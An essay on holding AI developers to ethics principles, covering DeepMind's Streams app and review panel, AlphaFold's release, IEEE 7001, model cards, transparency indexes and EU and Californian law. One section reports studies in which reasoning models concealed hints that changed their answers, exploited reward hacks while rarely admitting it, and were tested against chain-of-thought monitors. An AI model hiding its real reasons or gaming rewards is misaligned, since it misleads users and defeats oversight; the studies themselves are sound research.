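When DeepMind launched its health business in 2016, it announced a panel of unpaid outside reviewers to scrutinise it, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert. The nine members had £50,000 a year to spend on experts of their choice, signed no secrecy agreement and could talk to the press whenever they wished. They were required only to publish an annual report.

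The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) was mostly favourable. The panel's lawyer found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence or its contract. Its security consultants found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. The panel criticised the original data agreement as unclear, but it had no role in reviewing the Trust, where the regulator found the breach. A similar panel should also be allowed to examine the customer's side of a project.

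For its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote 12 principles and asked DeepMind to assess itself against each. One commits a company to produce and share evidence that its products work, and to "avoid over-claiming". DeepMind answered that it had heard good things from nurses and was waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation. The panel thought the preliminary data promising but declined to judge the Streams app until it had seen that evaluation.

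Nobody had yet shown the benefit, which was a usable answer. DeepMind had nonetheless signed up four NHS trusts by the end of 2017. No medical device rule prevented this, because Streams was registered in Class 1, the lowest-risk class. The UK regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in *Freedom of Information request about the Streams app (FOI-21-471)* (2021) that Class 1 devices need no clinical investigation before they go on the market.

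DeepMind also promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel thought the storage was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain in plain language what "connected" meant. Without a definition, a patient could reasonably dispute any claim by DeepMind that it had kept the promise.

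The panel worried most about whether DeepMind's commitments would last. It asked whether a new chief executive, or Google's parent company Alphabet, could cancel those that went beyond legal requirements, and recommended that DeepMind find a way to entrench them. The panel was similarly vulnerable, since a DeepMind executive made the final decision on new members.

### The clinical evaluation

*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, July 2019) studied patients who already had kidney injury when they arrived at the emergency department. At the Royal Free, the Streams app sent alerts to a team of 47 kidney specialists and nurses, who shared six iPhones and followed a set treatment protocol. The comparison was Barnet Hospital, run by the same Trust, which continued without the app.

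The main measure was recovery, meaning that a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its usual level by discharge. The researchers used weekly recovery rates from the nine months to January 2017 and from 18 weeks starting in May 2017, after the launch. At the Royal Free, they looked for a sudden change when the new system began and for a change in the week-to-week trend. They then checked whether Barnet had changed in the same way, since an improvement at both hospitals would probably have another cause.

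They found no step change in recovery at the launch. The odds of recovery afterwards were 1.03 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.87. The data were therefore compatible with a large improvement, a large deterioration or no change (a ratio of 1). The weekly trend at the Royal Free improved slightly, but not significantly more than at Barnet, and the improvement was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

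The results for the speed and reliability of care were better. Doctors at the Royal Free missed 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before the launch and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. The median time to deal with medicines that were harming the kidneys fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes, though this comparison included only 71 patients. Specialists typically looked at an alert within 11.5 minutes, but there was no earlier figure to compare this with.

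The fall in missed cases is the best evidence in Streams' favour, but the researchers counted a case as recognised when a doctor wrote it in the notes, and they collected these figures only at the Royal Free. Better note-taking, or a general rise in awareness of kidney injury, could explain part of the change. The specialist team and protocol came with the app, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

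In a companion paper, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019) studied patients who developed kidney injury after admission and again found no effect on recovery, with an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71). Cardiac arrests fell sharply at the Royal Free, but they also fell at Barnet. The cost of care fell by £2,123 per admission relative to Barnet (confidence interval £222 to £4,024).

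That saving leaves out the cost of the app. The researchers calculated that Streams would save money overall if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission. DeepMind was supplying it essentially free for the first five years, according to TechCrunch, so the hospital couldn't yet know whether Streams would still save money at its eventual price.

The research fairly clearly meets DeepMind's principle of rigorous evidence. The studies had a comparison hospital, a main measure fixed in advance and plain statements of their limits, including that 18 weeks at one hospital was too short to rule out seasonal effects. The principle is much less clear about what should follow from a null result. If "rigorous" means only that a study is well done, a company can publish a null result, keep selling the product and still comply with the principle.

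### Google, the shutdown and the court case

In November 2018, eight months before these results came out, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. TechCrunch asked whether the review panel would continue, and a spokesperson replied that it was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". Five months earlier, the reviewers had asked whether a parent company could end DeepMind's voluntary commitments.

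The move also raised the question of who benefits. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported observers' point that Google could now sell Streams worldwide after developing it with NHS staff, while the NHS would gain nothing from those sales. "Social benefit" doesn't specify how a company and a public hospital should divide the value of a joint project. One of the review panel's own principles came closer, holding that the patients and hospitals who supply data should "benefit appropriately" from it. Even that principle needs a figure, such as a share of revenue or a fixed discount.

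Streams did not last long at Google. Imperial College Healthcare, another London trust, began using the app in January 2019 and stopped at the end of July 2021, after Google Health said it planned to decommission it, according to the trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, nearly all the NHS trusts involved had reportedly given up the app before Google decided to close it. A hospital that reorganises its care around a supplier's app needs to know how long the supplier will maintain it, but none of the 2017 principles covers this.

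Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind over the data agreement on behalf of roughly 1.6 million people, alleging misuse of private information. He brought a "representative action", in which one person sues for everyone who has the same interest in the claim, so the claim had to be viable for every member of the group. That included someone who had visited hospital once for something minor and then posted about it on social media. A High Court judge decided that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning and struck out the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (11 December 2024).

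The courts did not decide whether the transfer was justified. In a claim of this kind, a court first considers whether the claimant could reasonably expect privacy, and then whether the defendant had an interest that outweighed it. Prismall's case failed at the first stage, so the judges never weighed the patients' privacy against the good that Streams might do. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) says the ruling probably rules out group claims of this type in information law. Patients who want compensation for a similar transfer would have to show what happened to them individually, which is expensive when each claim is small.

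### The AlphaFold release

DeepMind handled AlphaFold differently. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which helps biologists work out what the protein does and design drugs. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind considered the benefits and harms before release, under its company-wide Operating Principles. These contain six commitments, including social benefit, scientific excellence, and safety and ethics. They also list four kinds of technology that DeepMind will not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, certain forms of surveillance, and anything whose purpose violates international law or human rights.

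AlphaFold had an unusually good measure of success. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest ask research teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have only just determined by experiment. DeepMind couldn't choose the proteins or score its own predictions. Hospital apps have no such contest, which is one reason Connell and colleagues had to work so hard to find a fair comparison.

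To assess possible harms, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields about whether someone could use AlphaFold to cause harm with proteins, by accident or on purpose. DeepMind concluded that the system would not make this "meaningfully easier", because many practical barriers would remain, but that later advances would need a fresh assessment. It was right to judge the risk by how much AlphaFold would add to what a malicious person could already do.

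The experts changed at least one decision. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence AlphaFold predictions, but biologists persuaded it to publish them with clear labels, so that users could see when to rely on other methods. An internal committee of scientists, ethicists, engineers and policy staff then endorsed the release. DeepMind published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. It also partnered with researchers studying neglected diseases, because some experts feared the system would mainly help fields that were already well funded.

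The Operating Principles were more useful here than "social benefit" would have been for Streams, mainly because DeepMind attached a procedure to them. The principles alone were not enough to choose between open and restricted access, as "sharing knowledge responsibly" is consistent with either. The choice was based on the experts' reasoning, which outsiders know only from DeepMind's summary. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't name the experts or report how many disagreed. They wrote in 2022 that they knew of no misuse, which would be stronger evidence if they had explained who was looking for it and how.

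### Impact assessments in 2025 and 2026

An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system will affect and how, with measures to prevent the harms. The Commissioner's main lesson from the Royal Free was to do the assessment early, during planning, while the findings can still change the project. Imperial applied that lesson when Google took over Streams, completing a full data protection impact assessment before it transferred its contract.

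Impact assessment has since spread from personal data to AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 42005, an international guidance standard on AI impact assessment, came out in 2025. Companies often require a team to complete an assessment before development begins, as version 2 of Microsoft's Standard did.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar procedure for public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI. Before first use, the organisation describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and what harm they may suffer. It also sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authorities of the results.

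That list is thorough on harm, but it doesn't include whether the system works better than whatever it replaces. A hospital could complete every item for an app that helps nobody. An organisation that wants to check a claim of benefit therefore needs a second document, an evaluation plan with a decision attached. For an app like Streams, the two together might read:

> Before any records leave the hospital, the medical director publishes a list of possible harms and a description of the smallest set of records the test needs. University researchers then compare two hospitals that use the app with two that don't, over the year before and the year after launch. The trust renews the contract only if the supplier charges less than £1,600 per admission and, relative to the hospitals without the app, missed cases fall by at least half and recovery rates fall by no more than two percentage points.

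The first two thresholds are invented, while the third comes from the cost study. Streams might have passed the first, since missed cases at the Royal Free fell by almost three-quarters, but the researchers had no figures for missed cases at Barnet. The confidence interval for recovery was far too wide to rule out a fall of two points, and nobody knew the price. Although the two studies were careful, the medical director could not have renewed the contract under these terms based on their results.

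### When the seller judges the benefit

Critics can fairly object that in both cases the party that stood to gain supplied much of the evidence. DeepMind staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, co-wrote the Streams evaluation. DeepMind also paid for the review panel, and its own committee approved the AlphaFold release. A company in that position can choose a flattering measure or play down a harm without lying.

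The Streams evaluation partly answers the concern about commercial interest, which matters less when the measure and the comparison are fixed before anyone has seen the data. The team had published its plan in *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017). The Trust sent the data to University College London for analysis, and an independent committee that included a patient reviewed every analysis before publication. The main result was disappointing for DeepMind but was still published.

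Another reply is that outsiders can't judge a system without access, which only the company can give. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind's panel on these grounds in comments to the Science Media Centre and urged other companies handling sensitive data to do the same. This is a good argument for giving reviewers access, but not for letting the company choose them or decide when they should leave.

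According to Computer Weekly, DeepMind suggested a third answer, which was to link part of its charges to the benefits it delivered. A seller paid by results has a reason to produce them, but also to choose a measure that is likely to improve. DeepMind would have been rewarded for Streams under a contract that paid for fewer missed cases, but not under one that paid for recovered kidney function. The hospital should therefore choose the measure, preferably with patients, before it discusses the price.

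These replies make company-funded evidence usable, but they don't give anyone outside the company power to act on it. DeepMind's reviewers could publish whatever they liked, but they couldn't make Alphabet keep the panel. The Information Commissioner, whom DeepMind neither paid nor appointed, obtained a signed undertaking and an audit. A hospital can get some of the same power by reserving the right in its contract to stop the data feed and leave without penalty if the agreed evaluation is late or the system fails it.

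## What transparency requires and how to check it

A hospital can't hold a supplier to an agreed evaluation without information that only the supplier has. Transparency principles promise that information. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines, more than any other principle.

Transparency covers at least four duties. Three come from the 2017 frameworks, and the fourth, documenting models, later became the main form of transparency.

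| Sense | Audience | What the duty-bearer discloses | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about partners and funding (DeepMind's unit) | The public and other researchers | Partners, funded projects and grant terms | A funded project that the unit conceals |
| "Showing its workings" (Sage) | Nobody outside the development team | Nothing | None, as Sage wrote it |
| Discoverable reasons (IEEE) | Users, bystanders, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | Why a system acted as it did | An accident that nobody can explain because the system kept no log |
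| Model documentation | Customers, researchers and regulators | How the developer built and tested a model, and its known risks | A release without the document, or with required items missing |

Checking transparency in DeepMind's sense requires a register of partners and grants. *We want AI to benefit the world*, a later DeepMind web page, names the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity, as partners. It also mentions "unrestricted financial grants to several universities" without naming the universities or giving the amounts, so readers can't look up any of the grants.

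Sage's principle is about rewards in training and requires no disclosure. Of the three meanings of transparency in the 2017 frameworks, only the IEEE's became a standard with tests.

### IEEE 7001, audience by audience

IEEE 7001 is the transparency standard that *Ethically Aligned Design* had called for. It covers autonomous systems, from robots to loan-recommendation software. Winfield and colleagues, who described the draft in 2021, define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular audience. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the audience can understand. They use "explainability" to mean the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

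An assessor takes five audiences separately: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience, the standard has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level describes a feature or document. The assessor checks whether it is there. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

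| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
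| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a robot can't reach level 4 without the logs required at levels 2 and 3. The levels for users don't build on each other this way, so a maker may offer the interactive guide instead of the manual.

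Winfield and colleagues score an invented example, RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection to a chatbot:

- Users: levels 1 and 2, because parents get a manual that covers risks such as addiction, and there is an online visual guide for them and their children.
- General public: level 1, because the bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up.
- Safety certifiers: level 2, because the bear has a toy-safety certificate, and its maker gives certifiers a description of the system and how it was validated.
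- Accident investigators: level 2, because the bear keeps a data log.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses: level 2, because the maker has done an ethical risk assessment that they can read.

The bear's original design had no data log. The risk assessment revealed this, and Winfield and colleagues assumed when scoring the bear that its maker had then added one. Without a log, the bear would have scored 0 for transparency to investigators, who could hardly have found out why it hurt a child.

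A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with only a manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement that a system is compliant "misleading". A buyer should first decide which scores the intended use requires, then ask for all five.

Developers can also use the same scales to specify a system before building it. In a second invented example, a company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is useful because someone can challenge the reason later, for instance if the company adds a learning system to the next version.

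Level 3 for users is outdated. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art. A manufacturer can now connect a toy bear to a language model that will answer fluently, and an assessor who only checks that the function exists would pass it. But the answer can be false, and the definition of transparency requires honest information.

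### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it includes what caused the answer. Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model by adding something to a question that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't take detail as a sign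 of honesty.

Their training experiments are relevant to Sage's idea of using rewards. Rewarding correct answers made the model's explanations more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also built six training environments in which a model could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that rewarding good results will make a system show its workings.

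Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions instead. It asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The method only catches explanations that lead to contradictory answers, so it would miss a model that misstates its reasons but answers consistently.

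Faithfulness also depends on whether the model needs the reasoning to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written steps. This is a good reason to trust a model's written steps for a long calculation more than its explanation of why a job applicant seemed unsuitable. A model can judge an applicant without writing anything and then add a respectable reason.

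These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method is easy to repeat, though, and a lender could write it into a contract for a loan-recommendation system:

> Before each new version of the system goes live, the lender's test team submits 500 past applications twice, changing only the postcode. In at least 95% of the cases where the recommendation changes, the explanation must mention the postcode. If the system misses that threshold, staff must not pass its explanations on to applicants.

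The test team would repeat this for age, income and any other factor it suspects. The test can't catch a factor that nobody thinks to change, but it would give the lender some evidence that the explanations are true. That matters because people tend to believe them. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. An applicant who receives a false reason may also waste months correcting something that didn't affect the decision.

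### Model cards and system cards

Unlike an explanation, documentation describes a model in general, so that someone can decide whether to use it at all. The best-known format is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In one or two pages, it covers, among other things, who made a model, what it is for, which data the developer used and how well it performs for different groups of people. A *system card* covers a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other large developers now issue similar documents under either name.

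A model card can only help people decide whether to use a model if it is published before they decide. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published one on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Experts told TechCrunch that the card was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its safety promises, and it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks.

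In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that there would be no separate card.

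Both replies rely on a word the company defined for itself. If a developer decides what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", it can always explain why no card was due. A better requirement would tie the deadline to an event outsiders can see, such as the first day anyone outside the company can use the model. It would also specify what the card must contain, since a developer could otherwise meet the deadline with a page of marketing.

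Many developers release a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it, but this isn't enough for transparency either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Developers can provide one, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

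### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the companies that make them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, present the third and latest edition. It has 100 indicators in three groups:

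- 34 "upstream" indicators on what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 on the model itself, such as its size, abilities, risks and safeguards.
- 36 "downstream" indicators on what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Each indicator is a question with notes on what counts as an adequate answer. For instance, one question is what the five largest sources of licensed training data are, and another is how much water the final training run used.

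The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices and scored 13 of the companies. Six of the 13 did not prepare a report, so the team compiled their information itself. An AI agent helped find this information, and the researchers checked everything it found. Companies could then respond to their scores and disclose more. Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index, in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

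The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and design. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of a good result came from the questions having been in the training data.

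The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter questions probably don't fully explain these drops, because IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved under the same questions.

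The index is good for finding out what a company refuses to disclose. It is less suited to judging whether a company keeps its promises, because companies earn points for disclosing a practice even if the practice is bad. Companies that wrote their own reports and corresponded at length with the team also scored considerably higher, so the total partly measures effort. A buyer who needs to know about training data should look up the indicators on that topic and ignore the total.

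### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws now require some of this disclosure. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | In force on 5 December 2026? |
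|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Organisations that use them | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and users of chatbots, generators and some other systems | People who meet the system or its output | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Regulators, companies that build on the model and, in part, the public | Yes, with extra time for older models |
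| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The public and the state | Yes |

Article 13 comes closest to the IEEE's sense of transparency. It requires a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to be clear enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must also come with complete, correct and comprehensible instructions. This information is meant for the employer using the system rather than the applicants it rejects.

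*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty in July 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a screening system in November 2027 and use it for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

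Article 50 of the EU AI Act is meant to help people recognise AI rather than understand how it works. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out the duties, which began on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition, and generated text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it. Ordinary editing, such as spelling correction, is exempt from marking.

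Systems released before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so the whole article now applies. Some guides give an outdated deadline, such as the 2 February 2027 date in agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*, which was written before the EU adopted the change. A company can use a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content to show compliance, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

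Article 53 turns model documentation into a legal duty. Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, who can ask to see it;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

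Models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Of the four duties, only the training summary requires developers to publish a document about the model.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a second code of practice, for general-purpose models, that explains how to comply. Its transparency chapter contains a form that lists each item of documentation and marks who may receive it: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories only have to consider publishing the documentation. The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, but companies that were already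 open may have been more willing to sign.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days.

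SB 53 would have left companies less room for the excuses they made in 2025, but some room would have remained. OpenAI could not have decided for itself what "frontier" means, but an outsider checking whether a model such as GPT-4.1 had crossed the law's threshold would have needed to know its training compute, which is among the things companies disclose least. Google could still have argued that a model was "experimental", because SB 53 does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, but that argument would have been weak for a model the general public could use.

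Article 50, Article 53 and SB 53 do not entitle a user to the reason for a particular answer. Anyone who needs that reason has to get it through a contract or another law.

### Security, trade secrets and too much information

A company can reasonably object that full disclosure helps attackers. Winfield and colleagues agree, noting that secrecy is often the first line of defence in security. They add that an explanation can also invade privacy, for example if RoboTED explains its behaviour by revealing something personal about the child who owns it.

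How much a developer should disclose depends mostly on the audience. An accident investigator may need the bear's full log, but a neighbour only needs to know that the bear is a robot with cameras. Disclosure can also be limited to the method. A supplier of medical software can tell hospitals that it encrypts patient records, and let an assessor verify this, without giving anyone the key. A developer should still keep some facts from the public, such as detailed instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, and a transparency requirement should name a regulator or auditor who sees them instead.

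Trade secrets are a harder case because the company claiming the secret may also have something to hide. IBM scored 95 on the index, which shows that a business can disclose nearly everything on it and survive. But disclosure might cost OpenAI or Google more, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do. Wan and colleagues treat the cost of transparency as an open question.

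The laws deal with this by separating confidential disclosure from publication. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to give it access to an AI system and explain it, but the decisions the Office publishes must respect confidential information. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in published documents. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years. Similar terms would be sensible in a contract, because a supplier that has to justify every deletion, and knows that an auditor may read the original, has less reason to call an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

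The last objection is that nobody reads all of the documentation. Mitchell and colleagues imagined a card of one or two pages, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Safety researchers can use that much detail, but a hospital manager choosing software probably can't. A company could also bury a bad result on page 90 and claim to have disclosed it.

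Researchers need the long document, but the manager also needs a short summary with references to the pages behind each statement. The company can test the summary by giving ten hospital buyers half an hour with it, then asking them whether the developer tested the model on children's records, how often the model was wrong and what it should not be used for. If fewer than nine answer all three questions correctly, the company has to rewrite the summary before release.

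## What inclusiveness and diversity require and how to check them

Companies use "inclusive" and "diverse" for two kinds of commitment: *performance*, which concerns the people for whom a system works, and *participation*, which concerns the people who take part in decisions about it. A hospital buyer who asks whether a developer tested its model on children's records is asking about performance, and would need to ask separately whether parents or paediatricians had a say in the design. A company can keep one commitment and break the other. For example, a dictation app might understand every British accent equally well even though no user ever advised its makers.

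Sage's principles are about performance. In *'Ethics of Code' for AI in business*, Sharma wanted inclusive products but didn't propose giving users a say in them.

DeepMind's two principles on inclusiveness and diversity are about participation. They call for many voices in the Ethics & Society unit's work and, in TechSmart's copy, for a technology "shaped by" all of society. DeepMind's later web page *Safety and Ethics* adds that the people who build AI should reflect the broader society, and mentions university scholarships and support for Women in Machine Learning. Hiring is also a form of participation, but an engineer from an under-represented group has no mandate to speak for anyone else.

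Version 2 of the IEEE document has no principle on inclusiveness or diversity, but its human rights principle can apply when unequal performance amounts to discrimination.

### Four choices in designing participation

Anyone who organises public participation has to decide whom to invite, at what stage, with what power, and what happens to the result.

An open questionnaire attracts people with spare time and strong views. A *citizens' jury* instead brings together a few dozen people, chosen to be a varied group, who hear expert witnesses, discuss a set question and give a joint answer. RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?* explains that the jurors are asked to think on behalf of their community but are not a statistical sample of it. Organisers who want to know whether discussion changed people's minds also need a comparison group. In Stanford's *National Deliberation AI Policies*, 202 people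 from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, and the organisers compared them with groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively, who had not taken part.

The stage at which people participate matters because early decisions are hard to reverse. *The urban right to AI* (2026) says that participation tends to feel like a token gesture when it starts after a developer has fixed a system's goals and data. It recommends that cities involve residents when they commission and buy systems. Residents who first hear about street cameras after the city has bought them can influence little beyond minor details, such as the wording of the signs.

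Researchers often describe power using the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published in 1969. On the lower rungs, officials inform or consult people. Higher up, citizens share decisions as partners, and at the top they control the decisions. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that found most academic work on participation in AI informs or consults participants.

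The result can be advice the organiser may ignore, advice it must answer publicly, or a binding decision. If the organiser doesn't specify which, the result will usually be advice it may ignore.

### The citizens' jury that DeepMind funded

The RSA ran a citizens' jury in 2018 in partnership with DeepMind's Ethics and Society programme, as RSA's *The ethics of ceding more power to machines* (2018) announced. The jury had to answer the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?"

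The final report, the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, describes how a market research company recruited 25 to 29 jurors from across England and Wales, split roughly equally between those who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. They met over four days between May and October and questioned 24 expert witnesses. Each juror who attended throughout received £355 plus travel and accommodation, which made it easier for people on low incomes to come. The RSA also held two workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because it expected a roughly representative jury to drown out their experiences.

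The jurors broadly supported automation in the National Health Service and were open to software that helped decide pay rises. But they wanted a trained person to make the important decisions, with the software only supplying predictions. They also asked for independent outside audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal.

According to the RSA, DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but had no role in devising or running it. This separation is a good safeguard against a funder who wants a particular answer. The RSA also had some influence, since it summarised each session and wrote the report, although the jurors checked the summaries.

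The jury's weakness was that it was asked about automated decisions in general. It addressed its conditions to governments and companies at large, so DeepMind could fund the exercise, welcome every recommendation and change nothing about its own systems. The unit had kept its promise to involve more voices in its work, but it is much more doubtful that society had "shaped" any technology. The RSA itself warned that holding a dialogue could damage public trust if nobody acted on the results.

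### Public input into how chatbots behave

In one experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the public a more direct role. It trains Claude partly with a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company didn't track. The researchers also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

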